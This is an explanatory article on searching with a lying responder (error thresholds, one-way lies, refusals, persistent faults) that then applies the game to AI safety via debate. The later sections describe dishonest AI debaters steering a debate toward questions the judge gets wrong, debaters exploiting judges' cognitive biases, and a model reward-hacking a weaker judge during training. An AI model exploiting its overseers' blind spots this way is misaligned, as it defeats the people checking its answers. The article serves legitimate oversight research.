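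With 30 questions, the questioner picks the wrong item in about 11.2 per cent of games. B or C has more "yes" answers than A in 6.7 per cent of games, and the questioner chooses wrongly after a tie in another 4.5 per cent. With 300 questions, or 100 for each item, the questioner is wrong in only about 1.25 games per million. For B to get more "yes" answers than A, more than half of the answers about those two items must be false. With an error rate of one third, that can happen in 20 answers but hardly ever happens in 200.

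Asking 300 questions doesn't help against the responder who always says "no". Each item is then consistent with the answers if exactly 100 of them are lies, which is again one third.

There are about 30 million ways to place ten errors among 30 answers, and only one puts them all on the ten questions whose true answer is "yes", making every answer "no". Random errors at a rate of one third would produce 30 "no" answers about once in 200 million games. A responder who chooses where to lie can produce them every time, without making more errors than would be expected by chance.

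### Certainty and high probability

A questioning strategy designed to handle chosen lies succeeds against every pattern of errors within the limit, whatever causes them. This guarantee no longer applies if the responder exceeds the limit by even one lie.

A strategy for random errors succeeds against most error patterns, weighted by how likely they are, and does not need a strict limit on the number of errors. In the game with 30 questions and a random error rate of one third, more than ten answers are false about 42 per cent of the time, but the questioner picks the wrong item in only 11 per cent of games. The few patterns that defeat the strategy do little harm unless an opponent can cause them on purpose.

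Strategies for chosen lies therefore also work against random errors, as long as the error rate is below the share of lies they can withstand. Wu and Wagner use this argument for the deletion method, since in a long game the share of random errors is almost certainly close to the error rate p. The version with 263 questions withstands any 78 lies, and if a quarter of the answers are false at random, more than 78 are false in only about 4 per cent of games. A strategy that works against random errors, however, can fail against chosen lies. Asking about A, B and C in turn works against random errors at a rate of one third, but fails completely if the responder can choose which third of the answers are false.

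The guarantee for random errors also depends on the errors being independent. In *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, Gu, Li and Xu (2025) distinguish the usual random model from one in which asking the same question again returns the same answer, so repetition doesn't help. Gu and Xu report that no method can reliably sort a long list in that second model, however low the error rate, unless it is zero. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) considers errors that may be partly predictable from earlier ones. Repeated answers may then be wrong together, so a proof that the search succeeds has to consider the probability of the whole sequence of errors rather than each check separately.

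## Which limits on the liar raise the tolerable share?

So far the responder has been able to hear the question before deciding whether to lie, and to lie in either direction. The prefix rule, which limits how early the lies can come, raises the adaptive threshold from 1/3 to 1/2. The table shows how other rule changes affect the share of false or missing answers that a questioner can tolerate when searching a long list with membership questions.

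| Rule | Batch | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| The responder may lie freely | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The only possible lie is a false "yes" | 1/4 | Any share below 1 |
| The responder may refuse to answer, but not lie | 1/2 | Any share below 1 |
| The responder picks which answers to falsify before seeing the questions | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The questioner may name two items instead of one | 1/4 | 3/7 |

When the responder has to pick in advance, the questioner succeeds with high probability but not with certainty.

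### Lies in one direction

Some medical tests produce false positives but no false negatives. A responder with the same limit may say "yes" falsely, but every "no" is true. The game is the same if only "no" can be false, because the questioner can ask about the complement of each set instead.

With a fixed budget of k lies, letting the responder lie only when the true answer is "no" helps the questioner only a little. Dumitriu and Spencer (2002), in *The Liar Game over an Arbitrary Channel*, report that in a long game the questioner can then handle about 2^k times as many items as when both answers can be false. Each extra question roughly doubles the number of items the questioner can handle, so the restriction saves about one question per lie. The true answer is "no" for about half of the questions, so the restriction reduces the number of ways to place k lies by a factor of about 2^k.

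If the responder can lie only by saying "yes" when the truth is "no", the questioner needs 24 questions instead of 25 for a million numbers and one lie. The questioner gives each number its own string of twenty binary digits with at most 15 ones (there are 1,042,380 such strings) and asks whether each digit is 1. After these twenty answers, at most 16 candidates remain, and at most one of them fits the answers without a lie. The questioner chooses the last four questions so that the true answer for that candidate is always "yes", which the responder cannot lie about. For the other candidates, the one lie is already used, so four questions separate all 16. With 23 questions, an item whose true answers include j "no"s uses up j + 1 answer sequences. Even if the questioner starts with the items that use the fewest, the 2^23 sequences run out after 986,353 items, short of a million.

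Dumitriu and Spencer also cover questions with t possible answers. Each kind of lie replaces one particular answer with another, so there are six kinds when there are three possible answers. If the rules permit E kinds, the longest list has about (t/E)^k × t^q/C(q,k) items. This length depends on how many kinds are permitted, not which ones, and Dumitriu and Spencer say they have no elementary explanation for this.

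When the responder may lie in a fixed share of the answers, the effect of allowing only one-way lies depends on whether the questioner can adapt. If all the questions are set in advance, the restriction doesn't raise the tolerable share. To confuse two items, the responder says "yes" to every question on which their true answers differ. If both items have the same number of true "yes" answers, half of those replies are lies for one item and half are lies for the other. An unrestricted responder would need just as many lies. With q questions, an item can have only q + 1 possible numbers of true "yes" answers, so a large part of any long list of items shares the same number. *Bounds for the capacity error function for unidirectional channels with noiseless feedback* (Deppe, Lebedev and Maringer, 2020) credits Bassalygo with proving that the best rate is the same for one-way and unrestricted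 lies. *Two-stage coding over the Z-channel* (2020) points out that the rate is therefore still zero when the share of lies is above one quarter.

In the adaptive game, the responder's strategy with three candidates no longer works, because it relied on always having an answer that was a lie for at most one candidate. If the questioner now asks "Is it A?", a "no" rules out A for good, while a "yes" counts as a lie for both B and C.

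The deletion method also needs fewer questions when the responder can lie only by saying "yes". In the ordinary method, two "no" answers in a row signal a mistake in the record, and each lie wastes three questions. A responder limited to false "yes" answers cannot fake this signal, and any wrong digit must be a 1 that should have been a 0, so the questioner can delete the two 0s and correct the digit before them without asking about it again. Deppe and colleagues show that each lie then wastes two questions, so the method works up to a lie share of 1/2. For a million items and a share of 30 per cent, it takes 69 questions instead of 263. A version of the method has the same limit when all the lies go in one direction but the questioner doesn't know which.

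A questioner who knows which answer can be false can win against any share of lies below 1, not only shares below one half. Deppe, Lebedev and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Coding with Noiseless Feedback over the Z-channel*. They describe the method for false "no" answers, but it works the same way for false "yes" answers. The questioner numbers the n candidates from 0 to n − 1, keeps count of the "no" answers, and each time asks, "Is the item's number equal to the count so far?"

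Suppose the item is number 3. The true answer is "no" until the count reaches 3. The responder can hold the count back by saying "yes", but each delay uses up a lie. Once the count is 3, the true answer is "yes", and the responder must keep giving it, so the count can never go past the right number. The method takes n − 1 + k questions. With ten candidates, 90 questions are enough even if up to 81 of the answers (90 per cent) are lies.

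This would be very slow for a long list, so the questioner first shortens the list using blocks of questions. In a block of four, for example, the questioner splits the candidates into six groups and gives each group a different pattern of true answers with exactly two "no"s. If the responder says "no" twice, there were no lies and one group remains. One "no" means one lie, and three groups remain. If there is no "no" at all, the questioner has learned nothing, but the responder has used two lies. The missing "no"s always show how many lies the responder has told. With longer blocks, the rate approaches

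(1 + r) log(2/(1 + r)) + r log r,

where r is the lie share. Deppe and colleagues conjecture that no strategy can do better.

### Refusing to answer

If the responder may refuse to answer but never lies, the questioner can repeat each question until the responder answers. Each refusal uses up one question, so searching a million items takes 20 + k questions with k refusals. If the responder may refuse a share r of the questions, about log n/(1 − r) questions are enough to search n items, for any r below 1.

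In *Stochastic-Adversarial Channels*, Suresh, Ruzomberka and Love (2021) found the same rate, 1 − r, for a channel with feedback on which an adversary can erase bits. The adversary knows the sender's method and sees everything that arrives, but can do no more harm than random erasures would. Similarly, choosing which questions to refuse does no more harm than refusing at random, because the questioner can see which answers are missing.

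In a batch the questioner can't ask again, so it matters which questions the responder refuses. To confuse two items, the responder must refuse every question on which their true answers differ. In a long list, the closest pair differs on no more than about half of the questions, so the limit on refusals is 1/2, twice the limit on lies. Suresh and colleagues give 1 − 2r as the best rate without feedback when the adversary sees each bit only as the sender transmits it.

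The next table compares, to leading order, the number of questions needed to find one item among a million in the adaptive game. The figures for false "yes" answers are for the best known strategy.

| Share of answers false or missing | Unrestricted lies | False "yes" answers only | Refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 32 | 22 |
| 25% | 115 | 57 | 27 |
| 30% | 287 | 69 | 28 |
| 40% | No number is enough | 104 | 33 |
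| 50% | No number is enough | 163 | 40 |
| 90% | No number is enough | 5,247 | 199 |

### Choosing the lies in advance

In the earlier game with three items, the questioner asked "Is it A?", "Is it B?" and "Is it C?" ten times each, and a responder with ten lies could say "no" every time. Suppose the responder must instead write down before the game which ten answers, by position, will be lies. If the item is A and the questioner always starts with the ten questions about A, the responder can choose the first ten positions and every answer will again be "no".

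The questioner can prevent this by secretly shuffling the 30 questions, so that the ten lies fall on random questions whichever positions the responder chose. If b of the lies concern B and c concern C, the remaining 10 − b − c concern A. A then gets b + c "yes" answers, B gets b and C gets c. Neither B nor C can get more than A, and a tie is possible only if b or c is zero. A questioner who picks the item with the most "yes" answers, breaking ties at random, is wrong in about 0.6 per cent of games. With independent random errors at a rate of one third, the questioner was wrong in 11.2 per cent, because there could be more than ten errors. With 300 questions and 100 lies, the chance of a wrong choice is below one in 10^22.

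*Optimal-Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (2010) attributes this idea to Lipton, who used it for codes. If the sender shuffles the bits of a message after the adversary has fixed which positions to flip, and the receiver can undo the shuffle, the errors look random. The sender can then tolerate any share p of flipped bits below one half without feedback, at a rate of 1 − H(p). The adversary must not know the shuffle, so the sender and receiver need a shared secret. The 2010 paper removes that need by having the sender include a short description of the shuffle in the message, protected by a strong code and split into parts that are scattered among random places.

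Shuffling stops working if the responder hears each question before deciding whether to lie, because "Is it A?" is easy to recognise wherever it comes in the order. Keeping later questions secret doesn't help the questioner either. In the three-candidate strategy that Gupta and Zhang describe, the responder needs to know only the present question, the lie counts so far and the length of the game. The strategy works against every sequence of questions, including a random one, so the adaptive threshold is 1/3 again.

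On a channel, the sender can also disguise the bits, as *On Locally Decodable Codes in Resource Bounded Channels* (2019) describes. The sender encodes the message with a code designed for random errors, shuffles the bits, and then flips a random selection of them, called a mask. The receiver knows the shuffle and the mask, and reverses both. An adversary who sees the transmitted bits learns nothing about the shuffle, because any shuffle could have produced them with a suitable mask. So whichever bits the adversary flips, the errors land in random positions when the receiver undoes the shuffle.

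This protection needs an honest sender who shares a secret with the receiver. In the search game, the same player knows the truth and tells the lies. The questioner cannot hide a question from the responder and still get an answer to it.

The more the adversary sees, the longer the secret in the known codes. For a message of Q transmitted bits, *Universal codes in the shared-randomness model for channels with general distortion capabilities* (2020) lists the following lengths:

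- on the order of log Q secret bits if the adversary sees nothing
- Q bits plus a term of order log Q if it sees the transmitted bits but must choose from a fixed set of error patterns
- 2Q bits if it sees the transmitted bits and can choose freely

Even a partial view of the transmission lets an adversary lower the limit when the sender and receiver share no secret. Suresh and colleagues also consider an adversary who flips bits and sees each one as the sender transmits it, without knowing the message or the later bits. The sender may use private randomness but gets no feedback. The limit in this setting is 1/4, the same as in the batch game.

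The adversary first flips some bits at random while watching the transmission, then picks a second message that fits what the receiver has seen so far. From then on, wherever the codewords for the two messages differ, it tosses a coin to decide whether to flip the bit, so the rest of the transmission fits both messages equally well. The two codewords can differ in as few as half of the remaining places, in which case the adversary flips about a quarter of the remaining bits. The attack doesn't always succeed, but its chance of success does not shrink to zero as the message gets longer. If the adversary can flip no more than about 8 per cent of the bits, the attack does no more harm than random errors.

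### Accepting a shortlist

A questioner who settles for a shortlist can also tolerate more lies. In the adaptive game, the bounds given earlier for shortlists of one, two and three items are 1/3, 3/7 and 7/15. These are 1/6, 1/14 and 1/30 short of one half, so each extra item can at best roughly halve the gap. Gupta and Zhang conjecture that the gap does shrink exponentially as the shortlist grows.

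Shortlists help less in the batch game, where the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√ℓ for a shortlist of ℓ items, so halving the gap takes a shortlist about four times as long. A shortlist of two doesn't help at all, because the responder can keep three candidates possible by lying in about a quarter of the answers.

With a somewhat longer shortlist, a batch of questions can be nearly as efficient against chosen lies as against random errors. Suppose the questioner picks q membership questions at random, and the responder may lie in a share r of the answers, with r below one half. For any sequence of answers, the probability that a particular item fits is at most 2^(−q(1 − H(r))). If the rate is below 1 − H(r) by a margin ε, the probability that some ℓ items all fit is at most 2^(−εqℓ). These probabilities add up to less than 1 over all 2^q possible sequences when ℓ is larger than 1/ε, so some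 batch always leaves fewer than ℓ items.

For a million items and a lie share of 40 per cent, about 1,370 questions are enough to narrow the search to fewer than 70 candidates. At that share, no number of questions can guarantee finding the right item, even in the adaptive game. But if the questioner can also consult a source that never lies, seven answers from it are enough to find the right item among the remaining candidates.

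### Errors that persist

Repeating a question helps only if the responder might answer it differently the next time. *Robust and adaptive search* (2017) distinguishes lies from faults, which make the same query return the same wrong result every time. A majority vote among repeated answers protects against lies but not faults.

In the game with three items, suppose each of the three questions has a one-third chance of a false answer, and the responder repeats its first answer whenever a question is asked again. The questioner then learns nothing more after three questions, and picks the wrong item in about 48 per cent of games. Asking 300 questions doesn't change that rate, whereas 300 questions reduced failures to about 1.25 per million when each answer had a fresh chance of being false.

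With comparison questions, the questioner can still find roughly where a number is. Only one comparison separates two neighbouring numbers, so if its answer is permanently false, no other comparison can correct it. But many comparisons separate numbers that are far apart, and most of their answers will be true.

Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, study the same difficulty in sorting, where each comparison has a fixed probability p of being permanently wrong. No method can reliably sort a long list, because some comparisons between neighbouring elements will be wrong, and comparing those elements with others cannot show which comes first. For p below 1/4, their algorithm places every element within a distance of order log n from its correct position, with high probability. They prove that no algorithm can improve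 this bound by more than a constant factor.

Their method includes a search that finds the approximate position of a new element in an approximately sorted list. The search takes a number of comparisons proportional to log n and works for any fixed p below one half. It compares the new element with several nearby elements instead of repeating the same comparison.

Digit questions have no such substitutes. A questioner who asks for twenty binary digits, with a persistent error rate of 10 per cent, gets all twenty right only about 12 per cent of the time, and asking again does not help. With membership questions, the questioner can test the same distinction many times without repeating a question, because about half of all possible sets separate any two given numbers. If the errors on different questions are independent, the questioner again needs about log n/(1 − H(p)) questions, even though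 the errors are persistent.

Persistence, which makes the responder give the same answer whenever a question is repeated, doesn't raise the threshold for chosen lies either. A questioner who never repeats a question gains nothing from it, and one who does can no longer expose a lie by asking again. Even when the errors are random, asking different questions helps only if the answers aren't all wrong for the same reason. If one misunderstanding makes the responder wrong about a whole group of questions, further questions from that group will produce more wrong answers.

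## Are a debate judge's errors random, or chosen by the debaters?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which one wins. The judge will sometimes be wrong, and these errors don't exactly fit either of the two models in the earlier sections. A debater can't choose which answers will be false, as a lying responder can. But a dishonest debater can try to steer the debate toward questions that the judge gets wrong, so the errors may not be random either.

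*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way of training AI systems. Two systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. After training, users can take a system's first answer without holding a debate. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting.

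"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge may be unable to weigh everything that matters about the two places, but can probably decide whether two weeks is soon enough.

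A debate leaves out most of what the two debaters could have said. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) compares it with an ideal process in which the debaters expand on every argument and counterargument and a judge considers every branch. That process would take far too long to carry out. A debate follows a single path through the same tree of arguments, but if both debaters are good at choosing their arguments, the winner is probably the one who would have won on the whole tree.

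### From a million numbers to one

Another of Irving and colleagues' examples works much like binary search. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below one million. The answer is 78,498, but the judge can't count them all. Alice states a total and says how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is false and the two counts add up to it, at least one of the counts must be false too. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after twenty splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check twenty additions and whether one number is prime. If Alice tells the truth from the start, Bob has no false count to point to.

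Irving and colleagues prove that debates of this kind could in theory settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. The judge only has to make simple checks, but the proof assumes that the judge makes them correctly.

Suppose instead that the judge's only mistake is believing that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13). Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes. At every split, she gives the true count for the part without 91 and adds one to the count for the part that contains it. Bob correctly challenges the false count each time, which leads the debate to 91. The judge rules that 91 is prime, and Alice wins. She could win every debate about the total this way, even though the judge is wrong about only one of the million numbers.

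In an ordinary conversation, Bob could still point out that 7 × 13 is 91. The result would then depend on whether the judge can follow that argument, which is a new question the judge might also get wrong.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how many bits of a debate's transcript a judge has to inspect to decide correctly, and finds that very few are enough even for complex tasks. This saves expensive human time, but it also leaves few other decisions to contradict a wrong one.

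### The debate as a Rényi–Ulam game

The example with 91 suggests how to read a debate as a search with lies.

| In the game | In a debate |
|---|---|
| The unknown item | The right answer to the original question |
| The questioner | The protocol, whose rules determine which questions can come next and what conclusion follows |
| The responder's answers | The judge's decisions on the small questions |
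| Lies | The judge's wrong decisions |
| The responder's choice of when to lie | A dishonest debater's influence on which questions come up |
| The limit on lies | None, unless someone can show that the judge makes few errors in each debate |

This mapping is an interpretation. Geoffrey Irving's 2025 post for the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) discusses how a debate protocol might cope with systematic human error but does not mention the game. Results proved about the game apply to debate only if the game's assumptions also hold there.

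In the game, the responder knows the truth and chooses which answers will be false. In a debate, the judge gives false answers unintentionally, and the dishonest debater can only try to cause them. This makes the debater weaker than the responder, who can lie about anything. For example, the three-candidate strategy behind the 1/3 threshold needs a player who can answer any question either way, depending on the lie counts so far. A debater can't do this if the judge gets most of the relevant questions right.

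A debater may also be able to change the judge's answer to a question by presenting it differently. To keep the mapping simple, we can count the presentation as part of the question. "Is 91 prime?" and the same question after a misleading argument are then two questions, and the judge may get only the second one wrong.

The thresholds also assume that the questioner plays optimally. In the debate about primes, only one of the judge's 21 decisions is wrong, less than 5 per cent, but the verdict is still wrong. The protocol includes each question only once and has no cross-checks, so the error goes undetected. A single lie defeats ordinary binary search for the same reason. Even a guarantee that the judge is wrong less than a third of the time would therefore not protect a debate unless the protocol also included enough extra questions to correct the errors.

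### One per cent of which questions?

The lie share is the fraction of answers in a single game that are lies. A judge's measured accuracy, by contrast, comes from testing the judge on a sample of questions from a larger population. Let the error set be all the questions the judge would answer wrongly, and let ε be the probability that a question drawn from a stated distribution falls in it.

Suppose there are a million possible questions, all equally common, and the judge answers 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, wrongly. In a debate, the judge is asked 100 questions. If these were drawn at random, the judge would get about one wrong on average, and the chance of getting more than a third wrong would be less than one in 10^41. But a debater with full control over the questions could take all 100 from those 10,000, and the judge would be wrong every time despite being 99 per cent accurate across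 the million. The debater would have enough of these questions left for another 99 debates.

Against such a debater, the share of wrong answers stays below one third only if the error set contains at most 33 of the million questions, or 0.0033 per cent. Even that limit assumes no question comes up twice.

Real debaters have less control, since the opponent also influences the path of the debate and the questions have to bear on the dispute. The harm they can do depends on how much more often they can bring up the questions the judge gets wrong. If no question is more than c times as common in debates as in the population that researchers sampled, the judge's error rate in debates can be at most c times the measured rate. With a measured rate of 1 per cent, the rate in debates can reach 10 per cent if c is 10, and the judge could get every question wrong if c is 100.

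In the UK AISI post, Irving draws the same distinction between the natural distribution, which might be the questions people normally receive, and the induced distribution, which is the questions the judge faces once the debaters have learned to play well. Irving calls the two "super different" and warns that debaters could choose a strange distribution of questions, mostly from the small fraction that people get wrong. A low error rate on natural questions would then not make the debate safe.

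Researchers can learn the induced distribution by watching trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. With either distribution, they still have to assume a limit on the judge's errors. The induced distribution also exists only after training and can change with further training, so a test of the judge on last month's debates may not cover the questions that come up next. Irving's proposed remedy, which would let one debater overrule a limited fraction of the judge's answers, has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide how to measure that fraction.

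According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), an earlier method called prover–estimator debate guarantees good results only on average over a distribution of inputs. The paper gives a protocol whose guarantee covers every question. Whenever a claim is false, the honest debater can efficiently find a flawed part to show the human judge. But the honest debater still loses if the judge can't see the flaw.

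### Persistent errors and reliable answers

A judge with a mistaken belief will probably give the same wrong answer if asked again, so many of a judge's errors are persistent in the sense of the previous section. The UK AISI post distinguishes noise, which a protocol can overcome by sampling often enough, from systematic error, which a protocol can avoid only by asking different questions.

Further checking may strengthen a wrong belief. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw answers from the language model GPT-4, 75 per cent of which were right, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. The experiment's two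 groups were 73 and 74 per cent accurate in the end, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. Nobody argued against the model's answers, and an opponent might have found the evidence that the participants missed.

Debate also has an advantage over the game, because a judge may be reliable on some questions whatever the debaters do, while any answer in the game may be a lie. For example, the judge of the debate about primes can check additions. Irving notes in the post that people could handle errors by other means if they knew where the errors were, so the difficult errors are the ones they can't locate.

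A protocol that could always bring a dispute to a question the judge answers reliably would tolerate many errors elsewhere. In the earlier example with a lie share of 40 per cent, seven answers from a source that never lies were enough to pick the right item from the shortlist. But a dishonest debater would try to keep the dispute away from such questions, and the example with 91 shows that a protocol may have no way to prevent this.

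### Experiments with AI judges

A small test in the 2018 proposal shows how debaters can change which errors matter. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Irving and colleagues then let two AI players, who could see the whole image, take turns revealing pixels. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, which it had to name in advance. The honest player won on 88.9 per cent of the images. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2 per cent of the time when they were chosen randomly, and the honest player won on 85.2 per cent of the images when the players chose them.

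Debate made the judge much more accurate overall, but the dishonest player's wins came mostly from a few of the judge's weaknesses. When the judge saw random pixels, its errors were scattered over many pairs of digits. In the debates, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and the easiest were passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this probably happened because the players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. The honest player therefore couldn't show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had a line.

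For each image, the liar was scored on whichever of the nine possible false labels worked best. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposed comparing debate designs by a similar measure, the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. Unlike an ordinary accuracy test, both measures account for a debater who looks for the judge's weak spots.

Later experiments used language. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes a design in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. The debaters can quote the story, and the quotations are verified, so the judge has some reliable evidence. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with such debates than with a single adviser, who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful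 Answers* (2024) found that stronger language models could help weaker judges in the same way, and that selecting the most persuasive of several candidate arguments improved the results without further training of the debaters. Human judges did better than AI judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks with no hidden text, and on these debate did not consistently beat judges answering alone.

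In most of these experiments, the debaters had not trained for long against the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge decided whether each final answer was right, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

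When the judge saw only the solution, its approval rose during training while the share of correct solutions eventually fell. The model had learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted because of weaknesses it had from the start. The reward was the average of eight separate votes by the judge on each solution, so these were not random errors that repetition could cancel out.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge read the criticism before deciding. The judge could then tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the true answers determined the reward. Debate raised the peak only slightly, but without it accuracy later declined, and nobody would know when to stop training if the true answers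 were unavailable.

The result depended on limiting the length of the critic's arguments. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long criticisms. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

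They also made the judge weaker by stopping it from reasoning at length. Its verdicts got worse more quickly, although letting the solver reply to the critic partly offset this. In another test, they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic made only slow progress, even though it could learn to classify the solutions accurately itself. The judge's errors were therefore easier to exploit than to correct, at least in this setting.

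### Experiments with human judges

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the style of an argument can change people's verdicts when the evidence stays the same. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers made four ordinary debates and 64 in which one side's arguments were designed to exploit a cognitive bias. That side was the truthful one in half of the 64. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

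The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so moving a manipulation from one side to the other changed the vote by about 17 points. The estimates for the four kinds of manipulation ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, so the study doesn't show which kinds work. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others.

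The judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The two orders were equally common by design, so overall accuracy must have been only slightly better than guessing. However, the order was fixed within each story, so this comparison is between two stories and two others, and differences between the stories may explain part of the gap.

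The size of the shift may not be typical of AI debates. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, which probably inflated the effect. But the debaters were following instructions and could not learn what worked on human judges. Debaters that trained against people for a long time might find stronger methods, or an honest opponent might learn to counter them.

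Some kinds of evidence also seem to have been easier to judge. Among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a judge can be reliable on one kind of question and unreliable on another within the same debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked whether debate helps judges overcome mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The 507 human participants were spread over five versions of the experiment.

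In the basic version, people chose a statement, read a debate about it and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = .028), which matches 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. In another version, the final question was about a related claim that the debate had not covered, and people answered it correctly 58.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

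People's confidence was some guide to which of their verdicts were wrong. In the combined data from two of the versions, 61.3 per cent of all verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 75 per cent of those in which people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only about a quarter of the verdicts were that confident.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Without prompting towards a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although this drop was not statistically significant, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from the debates than people did.

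These findings are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, because debate can correct more errors than it causes and still leave judges open to manipulation. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results concern average performance. They cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris and colleagues, who argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that what matters is how well judges do on the worst claims an adversary can reach.

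### Why 42 per cent is not a lie share

After a debate, the people in the basic version of Carro and colleagues' experiment were still wrong 42.4 per cent of the time. This figure can't meaningfully be compared with the thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2, because those limit the share of false answers within a game, and a verdict corresponds to the outcome of the whole game.

A judge's error rate on individual questions can differ greatly from its error rate on verdicts. Suppose a verdict is right only if the judge gets all twenty smaller questions right, and the errors are independent. An error rate of 2.7 per cent on those questions would then make 42.4 per cent of the verdicts wrong. By contrast, when a third of the answers were false at random in the earlier game with 300 questions, the questioner almost never picked the wrong item.

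A verdict error rate also doesn't show whether every judge gets the same questions wrong. If each judge had an independent 42.4 per cent chance of being wrong about any question, a majority of 101 judges would be right about 94 per cent of the time. If all the judges were wrong about the same 42.4 per cent of questions, a majority vote would have the same error rate as a single judge. An experiment in which each person judges one debate could produce a 42.4 per cent error rate in either case.

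In these experiments, a judge who guesses between two answers is wrong half of the time. The threshold of 1/2 in the prefix-bounded game depends on the prefix rule, not on guessing. That rule forces errors to arrive gradually, and nothing in a debate forces a judge's errors to do the same.

The thresholds also describe the best possible play on both sides. In the two 2026 studies, the debaters who faced human judges had fixed positions and had not trained against those judges, so more skilful debaters could raise the error rate. A protocol that cross-checked the judge's answers might lower it.

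## How could a debate protocol survive errors that debaters aim at?

A debate whose verdict depends on a single answer from the judge has no way to correct that answer if it is wrong. *Debate is efficient with your time* describes such a debate. Alice writes down the result of every step in a long computation, and Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. If there are 2^20 steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. The judge's answer about that step decides the verdict, even if the answer is wrong.

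To tolerate errors, a protocol would have to include several different questions that bear on the same conclusion. Repeating one question would not be enough, because a judge would make many of the same errors again.

### The cost of finding one flawed step

Suppose Alice's argument has 2^20 steps, exactly one of them is flawed, and the protocol asks the judge questions such as "Is the flaw in steps 1 to 524,288?" If every answer is right, 20 questions find the flaw. If up to 20 per cent of the answers may be wrong, interval halving takes 103 questions and the deletion method takes 68. At 30 per cent, they take 410 and 263. Like interval halving, the deletion method asks about a single range of steps each time, provided the protocol assigns the strings of 0s and 1s to the steps in alphabetical order.

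These figures are inferred from the game and assume that the judge can answer questions about ranges. To confirm directly that the first half contains no flaw, the judge would have to check half a million steps, which is the work debate is meant to avoid. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a protocol that spares the judge this work. It works like the earlier debate about primes, except that Alice states what the computation should look like at the halfway point instead of giving counts. But Bob's choices then replace the judge's answers about ranges, and the verdict again depends on a single judgement.

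The figures also assume that the share of wrong answers stays within the limit in this debate. A single question that the judge gets wrong every time can be enough to exceed it. Suppose the flaw is in step 700,000, and the judge answers every question correctly except "Is the flaw in step 700,000?" The search narrows to steps 699,999 and 700,000, and the judge then says the flaw is in neither. The questioner backs up, is again told that the flaw is in one of the two, asks about each, and gets the same two denials.

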